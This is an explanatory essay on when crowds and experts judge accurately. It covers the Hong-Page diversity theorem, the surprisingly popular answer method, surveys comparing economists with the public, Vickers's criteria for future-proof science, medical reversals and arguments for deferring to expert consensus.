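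Thompson also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing people's step sizes position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than a typical random group. But the measure may be flawed, because it treats people with the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they have the same three steps. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains the result by the variety of places a group explores, which fits the number of different step sizes in the group better than it fits Hong and Page's measure.

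Landemore and Sakai (2024) respond to the charge that the Hong-Page theorem is trivial in a conference draft, *Revisiting Plato's Cave*. They reply that all theorems contain their conclusions in their premises, and that this one still surprises people who trust experts. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address the problem of copies. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make the comparison fairer and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, still thinks critics were wrong to dismiss the original theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

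Grim and colleagues found a more serious limit to the claim that random groups beat groups of the best individuals. When every point has a random value, the people who do best on one circle have no particular advantage on the next, so they are lucky rather than expert. The researchers then made the values rise and fall more smoothly, so that good answers tended to be near other good answers. Success on one problem now predicted success on others, as it should with real expertise, and groups of the best individuals beat random groups. Random groups won again when the researchers allowed a larger range of step sizes. Mixed groups of experts and random members did especially well when everyone searched at once instead of one after another.

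The simulation also assumes that people recognise a better answer as soon as they see it. This is realistic for a mathematical proof or a faulty engine, but nobody can check a forecast of next year's inflation in this way. For forecasts and estimates, the effect of diversity follows from a simple identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

If the truth is 100 and two people say 90 and 120, their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Their estimates have a variance of 225 and a mean of 105, which has a squared error of 25. Diversity helped because one estimate was too low and the other too high. Adding someone who says 300 would increase the variance a lot, but it would increase the average squared error even more.

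### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes only a minority knows the right answer, and there are no track records to identify them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed asking people both what they think the answer is and how many others they expect to agree. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

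Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. John McCoy told Knowledge at Wharton that only 33% of a group of MIT students correctly answered no. On average, the students predicted that only 23% would. "No" was therefore the surprisingly popular answer, by 10 percentage points. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

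The method works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that many others don't. They expect to be in the minority, while people who think the capital is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with two possible worlds. In the real one, 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital. In an imaginary one where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% say so. People know these percentages but not which world they are in.

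The table assumes that people start out thinking the two worlds equally likely and then treat their own opinion as evidence. Someone who says yes should think there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. They should therefore expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. By the same reasoning, someone who says no should expect 66% to say yes.

| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
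|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction of how many say yes | 73% | 77% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The majority answers yes in both worlds, so its answer doesn't help identify the real one, but the surprisingly popular answer is correct in both.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals, where a famous city is often the wrong answer, but only 14% for general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, people mostly predicted that the votes would split almost evenly, so the method rarely overturned the majority.

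The surprisingly popular method also helped with expensive art. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional allowed for the fact that most art is cheap, so a majority vote counted that fact many times. The method in effect required only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive.

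The method can find an informed minority only if one exists. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. People could also manipulate the result by pretending to expect little support for the answer they favour. The method could fail even if everyone answered honestly. If 10% of a group believed a conspiracy theory and the group expected only 5% to believe it, the theory would be the surprisingly popular answer.

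## When elite consensus is more accurate than popular opinion

An elite consensus is a view shared by most members of a group with special expertise, education or position, such as economists or doctors. When the public disagrees with such a group, it can be hard to tell who is right, because the only answers to check against may be the experts' own, and using those assumes the experts are right.

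Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by checking whether more intelligent or better-informed members of the public agree with the experts. Sometimes later evidence settles the question without relying on anyone's opinion.

### Economists and the public

In 1996 the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University put the same questions to 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates. Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists*, used the answers to study who agrees with economists. Both groups rated possible reasons why the economy wasn't doing better as 0 (not a reason), 1 (a minor reason) or 2 (a major reason). The table gives some of the average ratings.

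| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Too much spending on foreign aid | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Companies sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Business profits too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Inadequate education and job training | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| People not saving enough | 1.39 | 1.50 |

The two groups agreed slightly about which problems were bigger. Their average ratings of all 18 possible reasons had a correlation of 0.30, according to *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, a post on Caplan's blog, Bet On It.

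In an article for the Mercatus Center, Caplan inferred from the survey that economic illiteracy is rampant among the public. The public's disagreement with economists doesn't show this by itself, because the economists could be the ones who were wrong. Some of the questions can be checked against other evidence. For example, the US government was spending only about 1% of its budget on foreign aid, so foreign aid can't have been a major drag on the economy. There is no such simple way to check whether high executive pay was harming it.

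If the economists are right, most of the public's mistakes are in the same direction. Caplan (2007) argues in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters* that averaging millions of votes therefore won't remove them.

### Intelligence as evidence that economists are right

Caplan and his colleague Stephen Miller looked for evidence that didn't depend on assuming the economists were right. They used the General Social Survey, a large, regular survey of Americans that includes a ten-question vocabulary test. People with higher scores thought more like economists, even after adjusting for education, income, sex, party and political orientation (psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Econlib, 2015). For example, they were more sympathetic to immigration and free trade, and less sympathetic to government intervention in business.

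Intelligence was the best single predictor of economic beliefs overall, but not in any of the four categories that Caplan and Miller studied. According to Bet On It's *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists*, political party and ideology better predicted beliefs about markets, and education better predicted beliefs about foreigners and trade.

Caplan and Miller's 2010 paper treats this as another reason to think that economists are right and the public is wrong. The argument has three steps:

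1. Intelligent people are more likely than others to believe what is true.
2. Intelligent people are more likely than others to agree with economists.
3. The best explanation for this agreement is that economists are right.

The first premise is well supported, with some exceptions, for questions with known answers, such as those on financial literacy tests. The survey supports the second. The third depends on how likely intelligent people would be to agree with economists if the economists were wrong.

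Suppose someone initially thinks economists are 50% likely to be right about something. Suppose also that if the economists are right, there is a 90% chance that intelligent people will side with them more than others do. If that chance is only 30% when the economists are wrong, then finding that intelligent people do side with them more should raise confidence in the economists to 75%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the chance is 60% when they are wrong, confidence should rise only to 60%.

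The second case is realistic if intelligent people are better at picking up whatever experts believe. In 1950, most American geologists rejected the idea that continents move. Americans who read a lot were probably more likely to know and share this view, so intelligence may well have been correlated with a false belief.

### Schooling, class and ideology

Economists and intelligent people could agree because they have similar educations. Bet On It's *Intelligence and Economic Beliefs* found that intelligence still mattered among people with the same amount of schooling, and that adjusting for intelligence reduced the estimated effect of education by about a third. Caplan adds that a ten-question vocabulary test measures intelligence imprecisely, so the true effect of intelligence is probably larger. But vocabulary also partly reflects how much people read, so high scorers may have learned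 economists' opinions from newspapers and books.

Caplan and Miller have a better reply on markets. They argue that university students get mixed messages, because economics classes discourage anti-market views while other social sciences and the humanities may encourage them. On foreigners and trade, education was the strongest predictor, and earlier research suggests that education teaches people to be more tolerant of outsiders. Agreement with economists on immigration is therefore weaker evidence that the economists are right.

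Economists also have higher incomes than most people and might favour policies that benefit themselves. However, Caplan's 2001 analysis found that rich members of the public were no more likely than others to think like economists. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002) tested and rejected the idea that self-serving bias alone explains why economists and the public disagree. Still, people with secure jobs and rising incomes did agree more with economists. Someone who isn't worried about losing their job may underestimate the harm that imports do to people who are.

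Right-wing ideology doesn't explain economists' views either. In the 1996 survey, 38% of the economists were Democrats and 20% were Republicans, compared with 34% and 30% of the public. Adjusting for ideology and party did not shrink the gap between economists' views and the public's.

Ideology is harder to rule out as an explanation for the views of intelligent non-economists. Bet On It's *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists: Further Evidence* quotes a review that found people with higher test scores tend to be more conservative on economic issues but less conservative on social ones. A single liberal-to-conservative scale combines the two kinds of issues, so adjusting for it could fail to account for a general liking for markets.

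Some of the questions also involve values. The psychologist Shane Frederick has argued that it makes sense to copy more intelligent people's financial decisions, but that Einstein's preference for apples over oranges would be irrelevant to anyone else. Jarrett (2010) reports in *Higher intelligence associated with "thinking like an economist"* that Caplan and Miller agree. Their argument therefore gives some support to economists' claims about cause and effect, such as whether trade agreements create jobs, but very little to economists' views on how much a lost job matters compared with cheaper goods.

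### What economists take for granted

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) found equally large disagreements but explained them differently. It compared a panel of 41 economists at leading universities with representative samples of about 1,000 American households. Across 19 statements, the shares of economists and households that agreed differed by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap was still 30 points between the economists and Democrats who trusted markets, whose politics were similar to the economists'.

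| Statement | Public who agree | Economists who agree |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars | 23% | 93% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% |
| The North American trade agreement made Americans better off on average | 46% | 95% |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 100% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% |
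| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 43% | 53% |

The gap between economists and the public tended to be widest where economists agreed most with each other. This is partly arithmetic, because if the public always split evenly, the gap would be 50 points when all economists agreed and zero when economists split evenly too. But the public clearly wasn't answering at random about "Buy American" rules or the carbon tax.

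Sapienza and Zingales think economists take a question literally and make the usual assumptions of their field, while other people don't trust those assumptions. A carbon tax looks cheaper if the government returns the money to taxpayers. Yet among people who preferred fuel standards, only 17% changed their minds when asked to suppose that the government promised to do this. About half of the rest said they wouldn't trust the government to keep its promise. Most people also knew that fuel standards would make cars more expensive, so they weren't overlooking that cost.

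The two stimulus questions also show how literally economists answer. Nearly all agreed that the stimulus had lowered unemployment, which would be true even if it had created only one job, but only about half thought it was worth the money. The public gave similar answers to both questions, perhaps because people answered both as if they had been asked whether the stimulus was a good idea.

Sapienza and Zingales go too far in concluding that economists' superior knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Their main evidence is that people hardly changed their answers when told that nearly all economic experts agreed. Support for the carbon tax rose from 23% to 26%, while the share who thought stock prices were hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%. This shows that people don't defer to economists, but economists could still know more than they do. The statement about stock prices involves no promise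 by the government, and the poor record of professional stock pickers suggests that the economists are right.

### Scientific consensus and later evidence

In *What is future-proof science*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) proposes two criteria for identifying scientific claims that will never be overturned. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. Vickers says that no claim in the history of science that met both criteria has later turned out to be false.

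New instruments have tested some of these claims. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, gives the examples of continental drift, the ring shape of the benzene molecule and the double helix of DNA, which scientists agreed on before anyone could observe them directly. Satellites can now measure the continents moving, so the consensus on continental drift can be checked against something other than expert opinion.

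The strength of this record depends on how many of the claims later evidence could have overturned. If 30 independent claims were tested this way and all held up, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, because a 10% failure rate would produce 30 successes in a row about 4% of the time. If all of 300 claims held up, the failure rate would probably be below 1%.

The diversity criterion is also so vague that it can be tightened to exclude any counterexample. Physicists in the late nineteenth century were very confident in theories that relativity and quantum mechanics later replaced. Vickers replies that nearly all of them were wealthy white men from a few Western countries, so they weren't diverse enough to meet the criterion. In a review of Vickers's book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Branch (2024) objects that the book never defines a diversity of perspectives, and that having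 few women doesn't by itself show that a community lacked one.

Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts*, answers that the criteria are sufficient but not necessary, so he can make them strict even though some true claims will fail them. This is a fair defence, but strict criteria make the test less useful, because many public disputes are about claims that don't meet them.

Agreement among scientists can fall short of Vickers's threshold even on an obvious fact. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed, just under the threshold. Physicists agreed about as often as everyone else, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the result. Some scientists may think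 that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One respondent said that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also help to cause it.

### Reversals in medicine

It's easy to find examples of experts being right or wrong. In a 2016 Quillette article, *Elite Opinion vs the Wisdom of Crowds*, the psychologist Adam Perkins argued that British voters had shown better judgment than the experts who warned that a vote to leave the European Union could cause a recession. No recession followed the vote. But Perkins wrote only a few months later, before Britain had left, and people voted on whether to leave, not on whether there would be a recession. He also chose the example because it supported his case.

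A fairer method is to choose a source of cases in advance and count all of them. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) did this for medicine in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They reviewed 3,017 randomised trials published in three leading journals, covering 2003 to 2017 for two of them and 2011 to 2017 for the third. They looked for medical reversals, established practices that a trial finds to be no better than an older or simpler alternative.

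About 1,644 of the trials tested established practices, and 396 of these (24%) were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals out of 495 (13%) in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

Doctors had widely prescribed hormones to women after menopause, partly in the hope of preventing chronic disease, but a large trial found that the mix of benefits and harms didn't justify using them for that purpose. Experts had also recommended vitamin A supplements for young babies in poor countries. In a trial in Ghana, newborns given the supplements were no less likely to die than those given a placebo.

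Researchers are more likely to run a trial when they already have doubts about a practice, and some trials are too small to detect a modest benefit, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of medicine is useless. One of the 396 reversals concerned yearly mammograms for women in their forties. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group, with a margin of error from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

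The reversals do not show that the public knew better, because most patients had no separate opinion about vitamin A or hormones and followed their doctors' advice. Randomised trials, usually run by other doctors, improved on the doctors' judgment. The public's clearest success was in predicting US presidential elections. Graefe compared citizens' collective predictions with experts' for the seven campaigns from 1988 to 2012 and found that the citizens' were more accurate.

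### People who reject scientific consensus

Laypeople who reject a scientific consensus tend to know less science than those who accept it, but often think they know more. Swordfisk (2022) reports in *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, study finds* that Nick Light and colleagues found this in research on eight topics, including vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified food.

Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) explains that Light and colleagues tested people's knowledge with questions about uncontroversial science, such as whether all insects have eight legs or lasers work by focusing sound waves. Using people's views on vaccines to measure their knowledge would have been circular. The strongest opponents of the scientific consensus got the lowest scores. They were also more willing to bet on their answers, which shows they believed them, and they lost money.

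Even uncontroversial questions can have doubtful answer keys. One item, scored as true, says that the oxygen we breathe comes from plants. Someone who knows that marine plankton produce about half of it might reasonably answer false. But one loosely worded question is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The pattern did not appear for climate change, evolution or the big bang. Light suggests that people's political or religious identity matters more on these subjects. Other surveys have had mixed results:

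- *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion* found that people who knew more about genetically modified food were more likely to accept that it is safe, but people who knew more about global warming were less likely to accept that humans contribute to it. On both subjects, people who thought they knew a lot were more likely to agree with scientists, the opposite of what Light and colleagues generally found.
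- *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) used European surveys and found the least positive attitudes to science among people with average knowledge and high confidence. It inferred confidence from how rarely people gave neutral answers, which is an indirect measure.

This research is a good reason to doubt a confident stranger who rejects vaccines, but it is little help in judging a dissenting specialist, who may know as much as the scientists on the other side.

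### Arguments for and against deference

Few people have the time or training to check the evidence on vaccines or trade, so they have to rely on others. Marginal Revolution argues that this usually makes it rational to defer to expert consensus, and that challenging that consensus responsibly requires expertise.

It is harder to defer to experts when they disagree. In July 2020, 239 scientists from 32 countries urged the World Health Organization (WHO) to recognise that COVID-19 could spread through the air in tiny droplets, according to Heidt in *Scientists Urge Consideration of Airborne SARS-CoV-2 Transmission*. The WHO later accepted this. At the time, someone who wanted to defer to experts could have followed either side.

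The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that a layperson could compare rival experts in five ways: by how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, whether they have interests or biases that could mislead them, and how often they have been right before. Arguing well is a weak test, because a skilled debater can defend a false claim. A track record is a much better test if a layperson can check it, as anyone can when an astronomer predicts an eclipse.

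Goldman also warned against simply counting experts. If followers would repeat whatever a leader said, true or false, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, argued in 2013 for using "common sense as a prior", which means starting from what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence. He recommended choosing these people by widely accepted signs of good judgment, not by whether they agree with you. New arguments can then change the starting probability.

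Suppose this group is 90% confident in a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1. Someone finds an objection that seems five times as likely to come up if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 9 to 5, or 64%, so the claim is still more likely than not. If the person has overrated the objection, and it is only twice as likely to come up, the probability should be 82%. Beckstead's advice to test unusual ideas on other trustworthy people helps catch such mistakes.

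Mitchell and Tetlock (2025), in *Psychological elitism*, argue that one group of experts doesn't deserve this kind of head start. They mean psychologists who claim to know the unconscious causes of other people's opinions, for example by saying that poor people who support free markets are deceiving themselves. They give five reasons for doubt:

- Rival theories can usually explain the same behaviour.
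- Indirect methods of detecting unconscious motives may be no more accurate than asking people for their reasons.
- The psychologists substitute their own view of what is in someone's interests.
- They treat disputed facts as settled, even when researchers disagree about what a test of unconscious bias measures.
- Two or three like-minded reviewers may be enough to get a paper published.

If unconscious motives distort most people's thinking, they could also distort psychologists' thinking. Mitchell and Tetlock therefore recommend starting from "epistemic parity", which means giving equal consideration to people's own explanations and those of experts. They accept that evidence may gradually favour one side and that psychology can teach people things they would never notice about themselves.

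Their argument is persuasive where nobody can check who is right, but it doesn't apply to geologists, whose claims satellites can test. It also doesn't conflict much with Goldman's, because both sides think experts should have to show evidence of their accuracy before people defer to them.

### Five conditions

The formula for pooled errors shows what an elite needs in order to be more accurate than the public. For two large groups, the elite's average has the smaller expected squared error if

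b₁² + ρ₁σ₁² < b₂² + ρ₂σ₂²

Here b is a group's shared bias, σ is the spread of individual errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. Subscript 1 refers to the elite and subscript 2 to the public. Nobody can measure b before the truth is known, so people have to look for signs that it is likely to be small.

Elite consensus is more likely to be accurate when experts get feedback on their judgments. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, but doctors who gave stroke patients compression stockings to prevent blood clots had no such feedback. In the trial that led to the practice being reversed, 10% of patients with stockings had clots, compared with 10.5% of those without. A doctor with 100 patients could never have noticed so small a difference, and could easily have credited the stockings for the 90 who had no clot.

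Expert consensus is also more reliable when experts have reached it by independent routes. Fossils, the magnetism of the sea floor and satellite measurements all support continental drift today. Its rejection in the mid-twentieth century had a narrower basis. Vickers and colleagues describe how scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia dismissed the idea, while those in South Africa were more open to it. If evidence alone had decided the matter, opinion shouldn't have varied so much by country. In *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, the anthropologist John Hawks warns of a similar problem within fields, where researchers often share the same advisers, funders and reviewers.

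Elite consensus can be more accurate than popular opinion only when the question is factual, because expertise about causes doesn't settle what people should want. The difficulty of predicting stock prices is a factual matter, but whether chief executives are overpaid is at least partly a question of fairness. About half of the economists in Sapienza and Zingales's study said they were uncertain or had no opinion on whether chief executives are overpaid.

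Experts also need to be able to disagree at little risk to themselves, or a consensus may be smaller than it looks. Suppose that 70% of experts believe a claim and 30% doubt it, but five out of six doubters say they agree to protect their careers. A survey would then find 95% agreement. The COVID-19 survey largely avoided this problem because its answers were anonymous. The economists on Sapienza and Zingales's panel answered under their own names, which may have pushed some of them towards the standard view in their field.

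Finally, the elite's shared bias must be smaller than the public's, or at least small enough that the elite's other errors don't cancel out its advantage. In the British survey on COVID-19, experts and laypeople both expected too few infections, but the experts were much closer. Professional forecasters predicted American inflation less accurately than households in 2021 but more accurately the following year, so a group can have the smaller bias on one question and the larger bias on the next, even with the same training and methods.
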